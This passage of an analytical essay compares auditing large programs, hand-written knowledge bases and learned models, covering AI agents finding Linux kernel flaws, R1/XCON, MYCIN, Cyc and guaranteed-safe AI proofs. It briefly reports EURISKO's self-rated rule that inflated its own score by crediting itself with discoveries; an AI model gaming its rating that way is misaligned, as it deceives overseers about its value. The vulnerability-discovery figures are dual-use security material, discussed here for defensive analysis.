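OpenAI has applied a larger version of this approach to Linux. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a system in which AI agents search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, judge how serious they are and write patches that fix them. One run, which cost about $1.2 million, confirmed 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it.

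A brief by the Chinese business news site 每经网, *OpenAI：利用新一代网络安全模型发现并验证948个Linux内核提权漏洞* (2026), gives more of the numbers. The agents started with 2,308 candidates and reproduced 1,724 of them by running the kernel. They demonstrated full control for 948, at an average cost of about 1,279 dollars, and also demonstrated 291 flaws that leak information. About a quarter of the candidates were not reproduced, so the agents, like the human readers, needed something besides the text of the code to find out which candidates were real flaws.

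At 100 dollars an hour, 1.2 million dollars would pay for 12,000 hours of human review. At 200 lines an hour, reviewers could read

$$12{,}000 \times 200 = 2{,}400{,}000 \text{ lines}$$

in that time, or less than 8 percent of the code in the kernel. They would notice many things that the agents weren't looking for, but they would probably miss many of the flaws in the lines they did read. The comparison leaves out what it cost to develop the model and what it costs people to check its work, so it favors the machine somewhat.

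About a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). This lowers the number of new discoveries, and it also means that somebody may have known about hundreds of serious flaws that were still unfixed.

Even so, people had been able to read every one of these faulty lines before any model did. The OpenBSD fault was in public code for 27 years. Finding it took a better reader that could also run the program to check, but no new data about how OpenBSD behaves and no crash. The value of an explicit text therefore depends partly on future readers, and it rises as reading takes less effort. An owner who publishes the full text of a system today allows an audit in ten years that nobody could carry out now.

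### How many faults are left

A scan that finds 948 serious flaws in a kernel lets developers fix those flaws, but it doesn't show how many others remain.

The results of successive models suggest that the number is large. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model with the same supporting software demonstrated only 166 flaws of this kind in Linux, so the newer one found more than five times as many. Carlini and colleagues also saw a jump when they ran three Anthropic models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The two older models each caused around 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Claude Mythos Preview caused 595. It also caused ten crashes of the most serious kind, while the older models caused none.

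After Anthropic had reported 112 bugs in Firefox, OpenAI's newer model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as highly severe. Some of these may have been in code that programmers added in the meantime, but it seems unlikely that all of them were.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and software engineers have borrowed it. If one search finds $n_1$ faults, a second finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults turn up in both, the estimated total is

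$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the newer OpenAI model found 948 flaws, including 83 of the 166 that the older model had found. It would then have found half of the known flaws, and so presumably half of all flaws, which would make the total about 1,896.

This works if every fault is equally easy to find and the two searches are independent. Two models from the same company are unlikely to meet either condition. If the newer model had found all 166 of the older model's flaws, as a strictly better reader would, the formula would give

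$$\frac{166 \times 948}{166} = 948$$

and the auditor would conclude that nothing was left. That would be a serious mistake, since the next model might find another thousand. The more alike two readers are, the more the method underestimates the faults that both of them miss. A search with no findings therefore shows mainly that the program has no faults of the kind that this reader can detect, at the price that somebody was willing to pay. A formal proof that a program has no memory errors is much stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the reader was.

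### Programs without source code

AI models also find flaws in programs whose source code they don't have, so these results may not show that readable code makes faults easier to find. Many companies distribute only the compiled program, without the comments and most of the names that programmers used. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview can analyze closed-source software. Anthropic expected its partners in Project Glasswing, a program that gives companies access to the model for defensive work, to also use it to test compiled programs.

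A compiled program is still explicit in that each instruction has an exact meaning, and functions, conditions and loops survive in some form. A specialist can read it, though slowly. The success of machine readers is therefore good evidence for the value of exact statements that a reader can take apart and run, but much weaker evidence that a system has to be readable for people.

The searches of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firefox can't show how much names and comments helped, because the models had them along with everything else. A useful experiment would give the same model the same faulty program in three forms: ordinary source code, source code with scrambled names, and compiled code. If the model found far more faults per dollar in the ordinary source code, human-readable names would be valuable to machines too. They might well be, because a model that reads `days_left` can guess that the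 number should never be negative, but it would have no basis for that guess in the scrambled version.

Names probably matter most for faults that depend on the program's purpose, such as the shop's overcharge, and less for memory errors, which are errors in any notation.

### More findings than people can handle

Linux developers are fixing many more vulnerabilities as machines find more of them. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, for fixed vulnerabilities listed in the public catalog CVE. Between versions 6.9 and 6.19, there were about 500 per release on average. The number rose to around 1,000 with version 7.0 and above 1,500 with version 7.2, and seemed likely to pass 2,000 with version 7.3.

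Developers fixed these vulnerabilities, and most of the rise comes from better searching. A Russian news item, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), explains that the kernel's developers assign CVE numbers generously because almost any kernel fault could affect security. Many of the faults are in parts of the code that a given computer never uses. It also cites Kroah-Hartman's estimate that at least a third of current AI models' output is completely wrong or harmful. He has banned automatically generated patches from one area of the kernel, except for genuine security fixes that the sender has tested on real hardware.

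That estimate differs from the perfect score for the 112 Firefox bugs because the researchers who found those bugs had confirmed each one with a tool before reporting it. Many people who send AI findings to Linux evidently haven't done that work.

Much of the work falls on maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. According to TechSpot, security reports to the kernel's developers have risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tom's Hardware reports that the maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one networking update were low-priority changes prompted by AI. His team now runs incoming patches through AI models before people look at them, which filters out some errors but can't replace human review.

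Repair can therefore fall well behind discovery. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because the researchers had professionals check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping the maintainers. OpenAI's system writes its own patches, but people review them. By early November, the company had submitted several hundred reports and patches for serious flaws, according to 每经网. OpenAI says maintainers have been quick to respond.

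Attackers can use the same methods in the meantime. At about $1,280 each, serious flaws in Linux are within the budget of many criminals. An attacker needs only one that works, while defenders have to fix them all and then wait for the owners of millions of machines to install the fixes. Publishing a fix also reveals where the flaw was. But defenders can search a program before they release it, when attackers haven't seen it yet. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has limited its newer model to a group of approved customers for now, which gives defenders some time.

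Maintainers have also reduced the work by deleting code that hardly anyone uses. Earlier this year they removed a batch of old drivers and the kernel's support for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. Together these had contained dozens of known vulnerabilities. They have also dropped the code for reading a type of disk from the 1990s. People had kept that code because it was once useful, but by 2026 it was used mainly by programs looking for bugs.

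## How far the comparison holds for explicit knowledge bases

When kernel maintainers delete a driver that other code still needs, the kernel usually fails to build, and the error message names the missing part. When someone deletes a fact from a knowledge base, the inference engine keeps running without any such warning and reaches different conclusions, possibly about subjects that the fact doesn't mention.

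Nearly all the evidence so far comes from programs, and a knowledge base may differ from a program in other ways that matter to an auditor.

### What a fact has that a line of code lacks

An auditor can check the statement that tires are usually black by looking at some tires, without reading the rest of the knowledge base. To judge the line of code `percent = percent + 5`, she has to know what the surrounding code is for, because the line itself is neither true nor false. Dividing the checking among a thousand people would therefore lose much less with a knowledge base than with a program.

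If every statement holds without exception, the auditor gains much more. Classical logic is sound, which means that true statements lead only to true conclusions. It is also monotonic, which means that a new statement never removes an old conclusion. If the statements $\Gamma$ imply $\varphi$, they still imply it after someone adds $\psi$:

$$\Gamma \vdash \varphi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \vdash \varphi$$

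An auditor who had checked each statement on its own and trusted the inference engine would know in advance that every conclusion it drew would be true. Reading a program line by line gives no such assurance, because lines that each look right can combine to produce an error like the shop's repeated discount.

Order also matters less if an engine only adds conclusions and continues until nothing new follows, because it reaches the same conclusions whichever rule it applies first. With ten rules, the auditor needs to consider only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders. By contrast, for the two threads that shared an order counter, 18 of the 20 possible sequences gave the wrong total.

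An explicit knowledge base can also show how it derived its conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project that used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window," and the system was supposed to give a chain of reasoning for each patient it chose.

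Little everyday knowledge holds without exception. One typical statement from Cyc is that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts (Lenat, 1995). Another, that you have to be awake to eat, has no "usually", although some sleepwalkers eat. A person checking such statements has to decide how many exceptions to allow, and the engine needs a way to handle them.

### One more true rule

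Suppose the shop starts to sell food by mail, and its knowledge base contains these statements:

```
Rule 11.  Parcels to a customer normally take one day.
Rule 12.  If parcels to a customer take less than two days,
          the customer can buy fresh fish.
Rule 13.  If a customer can buy fresh fish,
          the customer gets safety notices about fish.
Fact 11.  Dana lives on Gull Island.
Fact 12.  Gull Island is an island.
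```

The engine concludes that Dana's parcels take one day, that she can buy fresh fish, and that she should get safety notices. Then a shipping clerk adds a rule:

```
Rule 14.  Parcels to a customer on an island normally take three days.
```

This is true of most islands. Rules 11 and 14 now conflict for Dana, and the engine applies the more specific one, which is a common policy. It infers that her parcels take three days, so Rules 12 and 13 no longer apply to her. If Dana bought fish yesterday and the supplier discovers today that it was contaminated, the shop won't warn her.

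Gull Island has a bridge, and parcels get there in a day. Nobody had written that down because it made no difference until the clerk added Rule 14. Both delivery rules are good defaults, but adding the second made the system worse. Reasoning with defaults is nonmonotonic, so an auditor who has checked every statement can't infer that every conclusion is true.

She could trace the error easily if she knew about it, because the engine can record that Rule 14 overrode Rule 11. But a missing conclusion is hard to spot, and Dana is unlikely to complain about a notice she doesn't know she should have received.

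Long arguments make exceptions more likely. If each default holds in 95 percent of cases and the exceptions are independent, the chance that ten defaults in a row all hold is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Reasonable simplifications can also combine into nonsense. In the 1970s, James Meehan wrote a program called TALE-SPIN that made up simple stories. It represented falling as gravity moving a character, and it had a rule that anyone in a river who can't swim and has no friend to help will drown. When a character fell into a river, the program treated gravity as being in the water too. Gravity had no arms or legs to swim with and no friends to help, so the program reported that gravity had drowned.

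### Errors that never crash

A tool can confirm a memory error by running the program, but a false statement about whales or parcels in a knowledge base does not cause a crash. The inference engine uses it the same way it uses a true one, so someone has to check the statement or its consequences against the facts.

The world is in a sense the specification of a knowledge base, but nobody can run the world as a test suite. The nearest thing a knowledge base has to a crash is a contradiction. If an engine concludes both that Dana's parcels take one day and that they take three, at least one rule must be wrong about her. But an engine that always applies the more specific rule hides this evidence. The conflict between Rules 11 and 14 was the only sign of trouble in the whole knowledge base, and the engine resolved it without reporting it.

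### The growth of R1

The best-documented case of an aging rule base is R1, later called XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers order its VAX-11/780 computers in a huge number of variations, from about 420 supported components. R1 took an order, added any missing parts, and worked out where each part should go. McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes a version with 772 rules, 480 of which contained knowledge about configuring computers.

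There was no simple test of whether a configuration was complete, and much of the necessary knowledge wasn't written down, so McDermott got it by interviewing experts. When he pressed them for exceptions, they typically assured him they had told him everything relevant. But when the first version began to process orders, they would look at him "strangely" and ask how R1 could have done what it did. Over the next four months, R1's knowledge of the subject almost tripled.

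DEC then tested R1 on 50 orders. Six experts spent one to two hours on each configuration and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, R1 configured all 50 orders correctly. Experts then checked its configurations for more than 300 other orders and rejected nine, or at most 3 percent. People could evidently find and repair faults in R1, but they found them by checking its output, much as testers do with a program.

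Predicting how the rules would interact was harder. McDermott wanted to know how many different rules could immediately follow a given rule. He called an exact answer "more or less impossible" because he would have had to trace the effects of every possible customer order. In 20 sample orders the average was about two, and R1's division into subtasks kept it below eight. Excluding rules that only produced output, about a third were never used in the sample.

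R1 also relied on preferring specific rules. One rule puts an available power supply into an empty space in a cabinet. Another applies only if the power supply is for a certain kind of module, and it adds a particular regulator. When both rules fit, the engine uses the second. A reader who understands the first rule still doesn't know when R1 will use it, because that depends on every more specific rule in the collection.

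McDermott nevertheless thought that such a system was quite easy to extend. If R1 did something wrong, he usually copied the responsible rule and added a condition. Unwanted side effects were rare, and most stayed within one subtask.

That opinion did not hold as the system grew. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to write a successor in it.

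Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare". They attribute much of the difficulty to rules that were hard to understand and modify because nobody had specified their function and role well. They also propose making the policy for choosing between rules explicit, so that people could better predict what a rule would do. Programmers have much the same trouble with old code. However, XCON needed unusually heavy upkeep, more than a knowledge base about whales would, because its subject changed whenever DEC changed its products.

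### Following the effects of a new rule

The Hubble Space Telescope's support staff used a smaller rule base to turn astronomers' proposals into details for scheduling. After eight months of operation, the main developer handed it over to someone with little experience of the project. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, explain that the files grouped the rules by function, so a newcomer could easily find examples to imitate when adding a rule. But working out what else the new rule might affect was "a formidable problem".

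They proposed a map of the rules. It has an arrow from one rule to another if the first can add or change something that the second looks for. (For rules that delete things, they adjusted the method.) They measured how tightly a system with $n$ rules is connected by

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\text{number of arrows}}{n^2}$$

Software can draw such a map from the text alone, before anyone runs the system. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool. For the shop's rules, the map would have arrows from Rule 14 to Rule 12 and from Rule 12 to Rule 13. The clerk would have seen from it that a rule about islands could affect safety notices.

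The map can only list what a rule might affect, and in a large system that could be nearly everything. XCON's 6,200 rules allow about 38 million arrows. If only one in a thousand existed, each rule would feed about six others. With little overlap, a change could then reach every rule in the system within five steps:

$$6.2^5 \approx 9{,}200 > 6{,}200$$

Most of those effects would never occur, but the clerk would have to find out which ones could.

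### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections such as meningitis. When it asked about a patient, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply and what that rule would help determine. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reports that an attempt to teach medical students with these rules revealed how much their writers had left out.

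One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. Anyone can understand the rule, but the rule base didn't contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A reader needs to know that reason to judge whether to make an exception for a child with a fatal infection and no other treatment.

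Even a number in a rule could mislead a reader who took it as the strength of the evidence. A rule about patients on steroids gives the bacterium *E. coli* a score of 0.4 as a possible cause of meningitis. Clancey found that scores in rules of this kind generally mixed probability with costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. Two causes with the same score could therefore differ in likelihood.

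The order of the conditions mattered too. Some rules required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition came first so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. It was there because of an assumption that children aren't alcoholics, though it looks like a medical criterion. The order of the rules was more arbitrary. MYCIN tried them by number, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. A student who wanted to know why one question came before another would often have found no medical reason.

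More careful authors might not have solved the problem, because Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. He did write a program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the steps of an infection, such as how an organism enters the body. So people can make a rule base easier to understand by adding knowledge about its rules. But the statements that explain the most may not work best in practice. Clancey doubted that MYCIN should diagnose patients by reasoning through the steps of an infection, because doctors can't confirm many of them directly and experts use shortcuts.

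### What Cyc's record can and can't settle

Cyc is by far the largest test of hand-written knowledge. *CYC*, an article from the project's second decade, reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million commonsense statements on 100,000 general concepts. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, or about seven dollars per assertion.

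An auditor who spent ten seconds on each assertion would need almost 42 working years to read them all, about as long as for the code in Linux. Checking whether each one is true would take 250 working years at a minute apiece, although many people could share the work.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because it never achieved the general intelligence that Lenat had promised. Even so, people might have been able to audit it, since a system can be readable without being very capable. There is little evidence on this, because Cycorp's own employees wrote most of the knowledge and outsiders can't read its inference engine. A good test would give outsiders the relevant rules, ask them to predict Cyc's answers to new questions, and compare their predictions with a complete run. The record shows that a small company could maintain tens of millions of statements for decades, but without such a test,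 it doesn't show that anyone could predict what those statements would imply.

### Models that nobody wrote

If a machine learns an explicit world model from data, the parts come without names, and even local reading may fail.

Lenat met this problem before he founded Cyc. His program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, wrote and rated its own rules of thumb. One of these quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat read it and couldn't at first understand what was so good about it. He had to monitor it carefully as it ran to discover that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

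A learned method can also be strange even if the task is simple. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small neural network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`. The network instead turned each number into waves and combined them, so that its score for a possible answer $c$ was roughly a sum of terms like

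$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

for a few whole numbers $k$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest score. Someone could copy this method into Python, with every step explicit, and most readers still wouldn't recognize addition. Once a reader does recognize it, though, she can prove that the formula works for every $a$ and $b$. A neural network's numbers rarely allow that, so a translation into explicit form could be valuable even if it is hard to read.

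### Checking labels that an AI wrote

A language model could propose names for the parts of a learned model. As Wentworth pointed out, the computation doesn't use the names, so the model would work the same even if they were false, and someone has to check them separately.

One way to test a label is to give a second person or model only the label and ask them to predict when the part will be active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of a smaller network. Most of the labels scored poorly. Today's models would probably write better ones, and the parts of an explicit model might be easier to describe than neurons.

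The score can be misleading when a label applies to few customers. Suppose that a learned model of the shop's customers has a part called `n4071`, and an AI labels it "student". Among 1,000 customers, 30 are students, and `n4071` is active for 40 customers, 20 of them students. The label matches the part's activity for 970 customers, but 950 of these are non-students who don't activate it. Half of the customers who do activate it are not students, and a third of the students don't activate it.

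Even perfect agreement leaves some doubt. If a label matches its part in $n$ randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of mismatches is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 cases that is 1 percent, and the guarantee applies only to cases like those in the sample. If `n4071` really responds to addresses near the university, it may track students well until the shop starts delivering to professors. A better test changes one thing at a time, such as a student's address, and checks whether the part stays active. In an explicit model, the auditor can also look up the parts that feed into `n4071`, which may suggest what to change.

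With good labels, a reader could search a learned model for everything to do with students, just as an engineer can search a program for `order.total`. But a label is a claim that may have exceptions, so each label an auditor relies on adds another default assumption.

### Proofs about a modeled world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a different use for an explicit world model. Their framework has a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. People would not have to understand the AI itself. Xuan, who defended explicit models against gwern, is a coauthor.

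Suppose an AI controls a shop's fish freezer. The world model describes how quickly the freezer warms and cools, and the specification requires it to stay below −18 degrees Celsius. A proof could show that the AI's decisions always keep the freezer below that temperature in the model. But if the model doesn't include the door and an employee leaves it open all night, the fish will spoil even though the proof is valid. The published proof of binary search also relied on a model that left out something important.

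A simple bound shows how much this objection matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of harm that the proof allows if the model is adequate, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the world departs from the model in some way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion but $\delta$ is one in a hundred, the guarantee is only about one in a hundred. The large number of machine-written proofs in 2026 makes it much easier to establish a small $\varepsilon$ but does almost nothing about $\delta$. Littlewood and Strigini's work shows how hard it is to gather evidence that a probability like $\delta$ is tiny.

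One way to reduce $\delta$ is for the model to allow a range of events instead of predicting just one, for example by letting the door stay open for up to ten minutes in any hour. The proof then covers every pattern within that limit. But a broader model makes the proof harder, and it may force the AI to be so cautious that it is useless. Sensors can also compare the freezer's temperature with the model and switch to a simple backup when the two disagree. This works well for fish because they take hours to thaw, but it would help little if the first sign of a mismatch was the harm itself.

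The approach is most convincing for equipment that engineers already model well, such as freezers. It is much weaker for an AI that deals with people, because nobody can reliably model how they will respond. The approach also depends on readable labels. A theorem that `n4071` always stays below 0.3 gives no assurance about the fish in a freezer until someone has established that `n4071` is the freezer's temperature.

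### The three kinds of system compared

| Task | Large program | Written knowledge base | Learned explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reading | Usually possible with training | Usually easy, though the reasons and exceptions are often missing | Possible only where someone has tested the labels |
| Tracing | Good once engineers can reproduce the failure | Very good if the engine records its steps, but missing conclusions are easy to overlook | Complete as a record, but only as meaningful as its labels |
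| Fault search | Strong for crashes and memory errors, weaker for errors that depend on the program's purpose | People can check facts separately, but false ones cause no crash | Tests against data can reveal bad predictions, but not always which part is wrong |
| Prediction | Possible for properties that someone has specified and proved | Good for strict rules, poor for large collections of defaults | Proofs can cover the model, but not its match with the world |

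No one has built a learned explicit model of everyday life, so the last column is mostly inference from smaller systems.

Knowledge bases differ most from programs when their statements have no exceptions. A list of which components fit together, or a classification of living things, can come close to having none, and an auditor could check it piece by piece and trust the conclusions that follow from it. R1 began with a domain of that kind and still needed special cases almost everywhere. Large programs seem to be a fair guide to how hard prediction is when knowledge has many exceptions. They are probably too optimistic a guide for a machine-learned model, because most of the names in a program come from someone who knew what the parts were for.
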